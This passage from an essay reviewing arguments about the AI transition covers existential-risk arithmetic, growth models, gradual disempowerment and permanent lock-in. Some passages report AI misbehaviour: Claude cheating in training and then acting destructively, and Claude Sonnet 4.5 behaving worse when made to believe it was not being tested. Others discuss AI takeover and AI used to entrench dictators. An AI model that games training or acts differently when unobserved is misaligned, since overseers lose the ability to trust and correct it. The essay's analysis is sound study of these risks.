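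To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first Moon landing comes in 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

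Advanced AI would speed up some things more than others, because people wouldn't think or learn any faster and many institutions run on fixed schedules. American regulators, for example, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and in 2020 a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the last century at its ordinary speed with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

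MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but some problems will arrive before trustworthy advisers do, and some solutions work only if people adopt them early. For example, a company or country has a reason to agree to share power while it doesn't know whether it will win the race, but not after it has won. This supports the claim that choices made during the transition will last, whether or not extinction is likely.

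Speed also makes dangerous periods end sooner, an advantage missing from the story of Kennedy's 20 minutes. In the compressed century, the Cold War lasts about four and a half years, which leaves fewer years for a nuclear accident. Compression therefore makes things better if the main danger was an accident that could happen in any year, but worse if it was leaders mishandling a crisis, because they face the same crises with less time for each. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that fast progress makes good decisions harder, not that it is worse overall.

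### How much depends on risk falling later

The argument for concentrated risk has four premises:

1. AI's abilities are growing faster than the ability of institutions to control them.
2. The risk of existential catastrophe is therefore high now.
3. If humanity survives, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.
4. What people do now can change the odds.

Much of the conclusion depends on the premise that risk will fall, though this premise gets the least attention. Ord estimates the risk for this century at one in six. That risk could recur every century, or it could drop to one in 1,000 per century after this one.

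| Time survived | One in six every century | One in six once, then one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 83% | 83% |
| 10 centuries | 16% | 83% |
| 100 centuries | About 1 in 80 million | 75% |
| 1,000 centuries | Practically zero | 31% |

If the risk stays constant, this century accounts for about a fifth of the danger over the next ten centuries. The transition would then be the first danger but not the main one. If the risk falls after this century, this century accounts for 96% of the danger over the same period. Even then, the transition is the main danger only for about 22,000 years, after which the small later risks add up to more than the risk of the transition.

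Whether risk falls also determines how much a safer transition is worth, as Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, showed with some surprisingly simple algebra. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of one in six, this equals five centuries. Now suppose that somebody cuts the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *fr*. Survival secures the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which is

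*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.

The gain is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth, or *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity would probably die out within a few centuries even if it survived this one, so there is less to save. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century, no matter how long humanity could in principle last.

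A century is still worth a great deal. If humanity has a one-in-six chance of going extinct, halving that chance saves an expected 670 million or so of the eight billion people now alive. Thorstad argues against the much stronger view, common among followers of Parfit, that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than causes such as reducing poverty. He tries several ways to rescue this view while keeping the risk high. Suppose each century is better than the last, worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50 times the value of this century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half the value of this century if it is 20%. Suppose instead that one action could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century. At 20% risk, that is worth five-ninths of the value of this century.

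A fall in risk rescues the astronomical view much more effectively. This is the *time of perils* hypothesis, that risk is high now and will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries or less. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries and *V* is the value of the safe future that follows, the gain from the same action becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*.

The first part cannot exceed *fv*. The second can be huge, since *V* is 999 centuries if the later risk is 0.1%. But the second part shrinks quickly as *N* grows, because humanity must also survive all the other perilous centuries. Thorstad gives the following figures, in centuries of present value, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth from a starting level of 20%.

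| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can then expect a long life. That person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

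Amodei's timescale therefore helps his argument. If the perilous period ends within this century and later risk is 0.1%, the formula gives 20 centuries. But this result depends entirely on risk falling by a factor of hundreds.

The claim that choices made in the transition will last depends on the same premise. Suppose a choice made now would make every later century 10% better. If the risk stays at one in six per century, the future is expected to last only five more centuries, so the choice is worth half a century. If the risk falls to one in 1,000 after this century, the choice is worth 83 centuries.

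### Reasons to doubt that risk will fall

People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that, since future technology will be more powerful still, their reasoning seems to imply that risk will keep rising. He considers several reasons why it might not.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. Suppose wisdom includes unity, so that countries start acting for humanity as a whole. A country with 5% of the world's population would then be protecting twenty times as many people, which might make it care up to twenty times as much. That would help, but according to the table, risk would have to fall at least two hundredfold.

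Sagan also thought that settling other planets would protect humanity. It would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000. Thorstad asks whether a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth would really "find itself stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are many centuries away.

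Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* gives a more general reason for doubt. It holds that if invention continues, some discovery will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at making states cooperate. In a 2019 paper he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Cities might not have survived if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven, and nobody knew beforehand that making one would instead take rare materials and large factories.

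On this view, risk can fall only if people give something up. Bostrom considered constant surveillance of everyone as one way to stop a person with a black ball in time, and Amodei fears this kind of surveillance state. A permanent tyranny would also count as an existential catastrophe, so the premise that risk will fall must mean that it will fall without one.

AI might make the world safe by designing vaccines within days, verifying treaties, or running a world authority strong enough to stop any other threat. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI for a single paper. That leaves a large gap in his case when it is applied to the AI transition, since many people who fear the transition expect aligned superintelligence to end the time of perils. But he is right that they have to argue for this expectation, and the worry about who would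 control a world authority remains.

### Whether richer societies buy safety

The most careful argument that risk will fall comes from economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society that gets richer and more dangerous at the same time.

The argument starts with the *hazard rate*, the probability of catastrophe per year. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future years. This chance is above zero only if the hazard rate falls fast enough for X to be finite. Stopping all technological progress would keep the rate from falling, which would be fatal in the long run unless today's technology is perfectly safe. For example, a world that relived the twentieth century over and over would eventually have a nuclear crisis that ended in catastrophe.

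The model then lets people reduce risk by giving up some consumption. Technology sets the most they could consume, *A*. They choose to consume a share *x* of it and sacrifice the rest for safety, for example by monitoring diseases or banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*ᵅ*x*ᵝ. In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter.

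A poor society rationally consumes everything. As it gets richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the society starts spending on safety. The outcome depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, which the simulation uses, someone whose consumption doubles values the next dollar about a third as much as before. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because spending on safety then eventually outpaces the growing danger. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually. A hazard rate that first rises and then falls follows an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, named after the curve some economists have found for pollution.

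The simulation starts in 1949. Its hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2050. In the simulation, humanity's chance of long-term survival from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise this chance by 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten dangerous years.

Thorstad had criticised an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner for treating consumption as the cause of the risk, when the dangers that worry people most come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model makes technology the cause and still produces the curve. But Thorstad's other objection, that societies don't buy safety optimally, still applies. Protection from extinction benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Amodei gives a small example from the AI industry, where the filters that stop some of Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons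 take up nearly 5% of the cost of running them. He worries that companies will drop such filters to save money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if policy is bad enough for long enough, faster growth could increase the total risk.

The simulation also supports Amodei less than it first appears to. In the long run, its hazard rate falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve. Only about three of the 35 percentage points of risk arise before the peak around 2050. The simulated time of perils therefore lasts for centuries, with no sharp peak in the years when AI overtakes people. The model assumes steady growth of 2% a year, so it was not meant to represent a decade in which AI does a century's work.

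The value of hurrying also depends on whether the risk comes from having a technology or from developing it. If having it is the problem, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons that could go off by accident in any year, society should hurry to the point where it can afford protection. If each new invention is a gamble, as with Bostrom's urn, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. In an updated version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This conclusion applies to technology in general. Training a system that might escape human control looks more like a draw from the urn, so someone can accept the conclusion and still want to slow down AI in particular.

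### Whether society will have time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premises about the present. Electricity was a normal technology in their sense. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way, because hospitals, courts and companies have to work out how to use it, and will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile, they argue, society can adapt, largely by ordinary means such as regulation, insurance and better security.

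They agree with Amodei that AI's abilities are ahead of society's institutions. He considers this gap the source of the danger, but they think it mostly slows AI's effects, since an ability can't change much until people use it.

The brake works well against some of Amodei's five dangers. Mass unemployment, for example, requires thousands of employers to reorganise, and they won't all do it in the same year. The brake works badly against terrorism, which needs only one group willing to use the technology, and it does little to slow the development of AI itself. AI companies write their own tools, employ the people who understand them best, and gain a lot from using them at once. METR's tentative findings at Anthropic are consistent with this.

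In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a reasonable position on jobs, but it concedes a lot as a reply to Amodei, who says that the loop of recursive self-improvement has already started.

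In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November to study what slows AI's effects on society. They now write that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI changes society, but they want society to prepare for many kinds of failure, with alignment as one of several defences. They call the ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected part of this preparation. Amodei would support much of this. He too wants mandatory screening of DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks and stockpiles of protective equipment, which would be useful whether AI transforms the world in five years or fifty.

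Narayanan and Kapoor say less about whether risk eventually falls. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could never have predicted computers, and they decline to look further ahead. If they are right, the AI transition is slower and less dangerous than Amodei thinks, but that doesn't show that the centuries after it will be safe.

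### Whether anyone should begin

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

Developers don't write an AI's goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which "trained" human ancestors to survive and reproduce and gave them a taste for sugar because it helped them do so. Once people were clever enough, they invented sweeteners with no calories, which nobody studying early humans could easily have predicted. They argue that a superintelligence would find similarly strange ways of satisfying whatever preferences it ended up with, and that hardly any of these would involve keeping humans alive and well. It could use the Earth's matter and energy for something else,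 and people would be too weak to stop it.

Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't do so with an AI able to overpower its makers. In their view, tests on weaker systems don't show for certain how such an AI will behave, and if it behaves badly, nobody gets a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Amodei that the transition is the main danger, and they hold this view more strongly than he does. But they disagree with him about what can make it survivable. Amodei thinks careful companies and good laws can. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with present methods almost no amount of care would be enough, so the only choice that matters is whether to begin. They want governments to halt the race to superintelligence until somebody understands how to build it safely.

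Amodei replies to arguments of this kind without discussing the book. The usual argument for inevitable disaster is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI trained on many tasks will learn to seek power in general. He objects that people who argue this way mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He also says they assume that an AI single-mindedly pursues one goal, which doesn't fit the humanlike characters that models seem to pick up in pretraining. He adds that people who don't build AI systems badly underestimate how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong.

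This is a good reply to anyone who is certain of doom, but it is less reassuring about the odds, because being unpredictable doesn't make an AI safer. Amodei himself lists odd ways in which a powerful AI could become destructive without seeking power, such as concluding that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat every other player. In an experiment he describes, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training but left it able to do so. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the training environment. The fix was easy, but hardly anyone would have predicted it or the problem, and the researchers could try again only because Claude was too weak to do serious harm.

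Amodei also comes close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point about second attempts. He thinks hidden flaws are especially likely to emerge when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many new things, including hiding its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that it wasn't in a test, it behaved worse. Good test results for a much cleverer system would be hard to trust for the same reason. People also can't count on well-behaved AIs to restrain the others, since companies use similar training methods that could all fail in the same way.

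The remaining disagreement is about how far evidence from today's models applies to superintelligence. Amodei's evidence is real but comes from systems that people can still correct. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on analogies, including an imperfect one to evolution. AI developers can inspect their models and train them on explanations of why certain behavior is wanted, and evolution had no equivalent of either. Neither side has shown what happens once people can no longer correct AI systems. That uncertainty makes it hard to justify the claim that doom is nearly certain or the claim that "our odds are good".

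Someone can prefer to wait without being certain of doom. Ord estimates a one-in-ten existential risk from AI this century and about 7% from everything else. If humanity never built superintelligence and the other risks stayed constant, its chance of surviving ten centuries would be only about 46%, so a permanent halt isn't safe. But ten years of delay would add less than one percentage point of other risk. Even if aligned superintelligence would immediately abolish all other risks, the delay would improve humanity's chance of survival if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.3%. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay from diseases that AI could have cured, and it assumes that the halt holds everywhere.

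Amodei objects to a halt mainly because he thinks it wouldn't hold. Yet later in 2026 he signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reproduces the statement in his newsletter.

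## Lasting harms that could follow a peaceful transition

A slower pace would give people more time to prevent an engineered plague or a revolt by AI, but a society that avoids every sudden disaster can still end up in a bad state. Its people might gradually lose control of the institutions that run their lives, or ruthless groups might outgrow decent ones, and by the time anyone objected, it might be too late to reverse the change.

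### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence by small steps, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who developed the idea in a paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*, think it could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well.
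2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply will remove that dependence.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Each system influences the others, so when one stops serving people, their hold on the rest weakens.
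6. People could therefore lose nearly all their influence, permanently.

People's jobs give them political power, though they seldom think of them that way. A government needs soldiers to obey its orders, clerks to process its forms and workers to pay its taxes, and all of them can refuse. Nobody designed the ability to refuse as a safeguard, so people are unlikely to replace it when they lose it.

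Culture's dependence on people has also limited the harm it can do. Until now, people have had to spread every religion, fashion and ideology themselves, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write and recommend most of what people read could keep spreading an idea however many people it ruined.

### A state that lives on AI companies

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from wages and workers' spending and $20 billion from company profits. If a third of the workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose about $27 billion. Twenty years later, AI does nearly all the work. Five AI companies pay $18 billion each, and everyone else pays $10 billion between them. The government would now lose about $3 billion from the same strike, but $18 billion if one of the companies moved abroad.

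The government's reasons for spending money also change. Suppose a year of school costs the state $10,000 and adds $50,000 to a child's lifetime wages, of which the state collects $15,000 in tax. The state gains $5,000. Once employers stop hiring people, there are no wages to tax, and the state loses the $10,000 it spent.

No law has changed, and people still vote. They can demand good schools, and a government that wants to win elections may provide them. But people now have to achieve with votes alone what they used to achieve with votes, strikes and tax payments. Suppose one of the companies asks for weaker rules on its AI news service and hints that it might otherwise leave. The government agrees, and most voters learn about the decision from that news service. Later the police replace their officers with AI systems, which are cheaper and never refuse an order. People who want to reverse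 any of this have less money and worse information than they would have had ten years earlier, and they face a more obedient police force.

The closest real examples are countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue for taxing AI early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens pay no income tax and get free schools and health care, but they can't vote out the king. The comparison therefore suggests that people could live comfortably but have no political power.

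Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil and minerals do not generally make them more autocratic. But Norway still needs its workers, so even encouraging cases like this don't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

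*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models this problem with an elite that gives the public just enough to prevent a revolt. In a simplified version, suppose a successful revolt would be worth 100 to ordinary people, but an attempt has a 30% chance of success and would do them 10 worth of harm either way. They will then accept any settlement worth at least 20. If AI policing cuts the chance of success to 10%, the elite no longer has to offer them anything. The threat of revolt comes and goes, so the public can't rely on promises made while it lasts unless institutions such as the vote make them binding. This is a good reason to secure rights while people still have something to bargain with. An obvious weakness, which the paper concedes, is that revolts never happen in the model because the elite always gives the public enough in time.

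### Whether ownership and advice would protect people

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the best case against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people who earn no wages can still own companies, and that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any wages above that cost. AI advisers could invest people's money and warn presidents and chief executives who were about to lose control, and those leaders would have strong reasons to listen. He guesses that if alignment is solved, the loss of power by all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few.

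In the comments, Kulveit replies that shares are worth only what the state will enforce, so people who live on investments or benefits depend on the state even more than workers do. He also doubts that people who hold power formally will keep it in practice. British kings once set many taxes and spent the money. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer does either. Officials' AI systems might similarly serve the institution rather than its nominal head. If they served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

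The example of the king supports Kulveit's argument less than it seems to, because British kings didn't lose their power quietly, as another commenter points out. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. The commenter adds that persuasion also played a smaller part, since aristocrats read Voltaire and some came to agree with him. That kind of persuasion is closer to what Kulveit fears from AI-written culture.

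Davidson's objection works well against the claim that everybody will lose power. But he accepts that the argument is much more convincing if a few owners and officials keep control while most people lose it, and that would still be a disaster for most people. Aligned advisers don't fully solve this problem. An AI can tell a redundant worker which law would help, but the worker would still have nothing to offer in exchange for it. One person replying on Kulveit's behalf noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice was.

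Human ownership of all capital is also a legal choice. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, proposes corporations run by AI systems, partly so that victims of an AI's mistakes have someone to sue. It concedes that these corporations might come to control much of the economy, but notes that governments can tax them and redistribute the money. Relying on taxes and redistribution would again make everything depend on the state.

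Davidson also thinks gradual problems leave people time to respond. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further, objecting that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that makes them better. People protest, organise and pass laws, and they may start well before the technology arrives because they react to what they expect. A society that slid into powerlessness without serious conflict would be very unusual.

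Most forms of resistance need leverage, and strikes work best while employers still need the strikers. Workers may lose that leverage suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which smooth progress in AI can lead to sudden unemployment. If companies mix people and machines, they replace people a few at a time. But if every company is either all human or all machine, the human companies keep their customers until the machine companies become cheaper, and then they all disappear together. For example, suppose that human companies make a product for $100 and machine companies make it for $120, and that the machine companies' cost falls by 10% a year. After one year that cost is $108, and the human companies still have the whole market. In the second year it reaches $97, and they lose it. Real customers switch more slowly, but a worker in a human company could still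 see little warning in the sales figures.

### Measuring who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure how quickly people may be losing influence. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle a question if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who is in them.

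In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If four AI systems are each given a vote and the people keep theirs, a majority becomes five out of nine, and only one of the 126 minimal coalitions is all human. The people can then win without AI support only if they are unanimous, whereas the AI systems need to persuade only one person.

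Moon and Boudreaux call this route "AI enfranchisement". People can also lose influence because institutions remove them from decisions, or because an AI chooses which options they see. If an AI cuts 200 job candidates to three and a human panel picks one, the panel has very little of the power even though it casts all the votes. The end point in the model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so anyone using the measure must check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

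In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests simpler signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. These are easy to measure but hard to interpret. A doctor who never overrides a diagnostic system may have stopped thinking, or the system may always be right. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the same problem about figures for AI use and suggests interviewing users. A programmer who lets AI write all the code may well have more control over the result than before.

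*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real behaviour, looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent the messages nearly word for word. A few regretted it later, and one said "it wasn't me". The most common severe problem, the risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

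More worryingly, among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations more favorably than average. If companies train AI to earn approval, they may be training it to take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the rise, which could also have come from a change in who was giving ratings. Losing a skill also doesn't always count as losing power, and they give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

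*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a mistaken belief shared across a population could become very hard to remove, because models learn opinions from people, repeat them back, and then learn from text that people have written under their influence. In records of how people used GPT models, diversity dropped suddenly and stayed lower after new versions came out. That fits the hypothesis, but a new version also changes who uses a chatbot and what for, which could reduce diversity without anyone changing their mind.

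Kulveit and colleagues fear most that governments and companies will stop responding to people, but none of this work measures that. Researchers could test for it directly by checking whether laws still follow public opinion as closely in countries or industries where AI has replaced more workers.

### Whether growth beats everything else

Even if AI does exactly what its owners want, competition among the owners could be a problem. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, assumes that biological humans will eventually lose to AI as workers. That needn't matter much, because people could have AI work on behalf of human values, just as parents can hire a security guard to protect their children. The harder question is whether groups with good values would lose to groups with worse ones if both had equally capable and obedient AI.

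Suppose two groups start out equally rich. The first reinvests everything and grows its wealth by 10% a year, while the second spends some of its income on art, leisure and care for the weak, and grows its wealth by 9%. After a century, the first group is about 2.5 times as rich as the second. After 500 years it is 96 times as rich, and the second group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 1%.

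The generous group has still become enormously richer than it was. Being smaller harms it only if the larger group can take what it has, or if both need the same limited resources. It could also reinvest everything now and be generous later. This relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and then use that power differently.

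Carlsmith's main worry is a rival that nobody would want to copy, which he illustrates with imagined "locusts" that value growth for its own sake. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wants galaxies for some purpose, even a silly one such as making paperclips, would refuse to do this and so would arrive later. Good groups may have other handicaps, such as refusing to lie, having fragile humans to protect, or stopping to consider whether they are making a mistake.

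He distinguishes this from an arms race, in which a treaty to reduce weapons could make every country better off. A treaty can't help with locusts because they have nothing to gain from restraint.

The argument holds only if some group values growth above everything, its rivals fall permanently behind by using resources for other things, and nobody is strong enough to stop it. The competition must also last long enough for small differences to matter. Either attackers must be able to take resources easily, or there must be a lot left for the fastest group to claim. One commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at about 80%, and estimates that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. These are guesses about a kind of war that nobody has ever fought, and much depends on the physics. Carlsmith also admits that his argument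 is "a little cheat-sy", because he gets to choose the rival. Some possible set of values will nearly always beat yours, but perhaps nobody will ever hold it.

Carlsmith suggests stopping locusts by forbidding people to create them, or by limiting military build-up, reproduction and the settlement of space. A state able to enforce such limits everywhere would be frightening, and the limits could also end growth and experiment. He still thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of this control. That seems right if attack is easier than defence but premature otherwise, so it would be sensible to find out which is easier before creating a state with that power.

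### How early choices could become permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. In the past, people have nearly always found a way to regain lost influence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that they may not in future, because technology could remove what has kept societies changing.

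Rulers die, and their successors disagree with them. MacAskill imagines Stalin avoiding this problem by training an AI on his own personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A government could also write a constitution and train an AI to enforce it. The government would store copies of the AI in several places and occasionally start up the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. This would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to interpret the American constitution.

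Children also grow up to reject their parents' values. But if most future minds are digital, their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator could then design the whole population to be loyal, and wouldn't need to spy on it.

The first claims on resources could last as well. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every galaxy within reach. If star systems are easy to defend and each goes to whoever arrives first, the groups that happen to be powerful at that moment could keep nearly everything. Easy defence would protect decent groups from locusts, but it would also protect this unfair division of space. Auctioning the star systems instead would favour the groups that happened to be rich.

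A regime doesn't need all these tools at the start. It could use ten years in power to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the regime gets safer at each stage. If its chance of falling stays at 10% per stage, the regime has about a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or some 10,000 years, and it will fall eventually. If the chance instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever.

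Rulers have often expected their arrangements to last indefinitely and have usually been wrong, so there is good reason to doubt that anyone could manage this.

| Regime | What its leaders expected | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin dynasty in China | Ten thousand generations of emperors | 15 years | The first emperor's death, a disputed succession and revolts |
| Nazi Germany | A thousand years | 12 years | Foreign armies |
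| Soviet Union | The final form of society | 69 years | Economic failure, reform from above and the departure of its republics |
| East Germany | In January 1989, that the Berlin Wall could stand another 50 or 100 years | 41 years | Mass protests, police who held back and a Soviet ally that did not intervene |

The list leaves out some long-lived institutions, although nothing in politics has come close to lasting forever. Ancient Egypt had pharaohs for about 3,000 years, Venice was a republic for about 1,000, and some religions have outlasted every state that tried to suppress them.

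MacAskill replies that past change doesn't prove that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves wildly until it settles. The table partly supports him. The Qin fell because an emperor died, and Nazi Germany fell because it had enemies abroad. East Germany employed about 91,000 people full-time in its secret police, more than one for every 200 citizens, but in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 the forces facing some 70,000 protesters did not shoot. A ruler who never died, had no foreign rivals and used an AI police force would have none of these problems.

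The Soviet Union is a harder case for MacAskill's argument. Its leaders started the reforms themselves because the system worked badly, and loyal police could not have fixed its economic planning. MacAskill expects superhuman advisers to prevent mistakes like this, but a ruler who has made certain beliefs unchangeable may have made the mistakes unchangeable too. If the police, the army and the courts are all copies of one AI, they also share its faults. Such a regime could last far longer than any in the table, but its founders would be relying on technology that nobody has tested for even a decade.

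### What this means for the transition

These arguments seriously challenge the view that humanity will be safe once it survives the transition. Everyone could survive, grow rich and remain at peace while the government in the example above gradually stopped needing them. Someone who sees the main danger as a few years of heightened extinction risk would not count any of this as part of it.

But the story fits well with the view that choices made during the transition determine the end state. During the transition, people lose the leverage their work gives them, so rights, taxes and shares in AI companies will probably be easier to win before they lose it. Rules for dividing space will also be easier to agree on before anyone gets there.

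Harm from competition depends less clearly on choices made during the transition. However wisely people acted then, a group that values only growth could appear a thousand years later. Only a rule that lasted that long could stop it, and setting up such a rule would take the same methods a dictator would use to rule forever. An early choice could therefore settle the matter only by locking something in before anyone knew whether it was right.

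It is also unclear how much of the long-run future the transition will settle. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good that future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. That is a large share for one century, but it would leave about two-thirds for later generations to decide.

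## How fast to advance, and who can set the pace

If choices made during the transition have lasting effects, time to make them well is valuable. A slower pace would give researchers longer to make AI safe and governments longer to adapt. It would also postpone any cures AI could bring and leave humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war, pandemics and other existing dangers.

### What a year of delay costs

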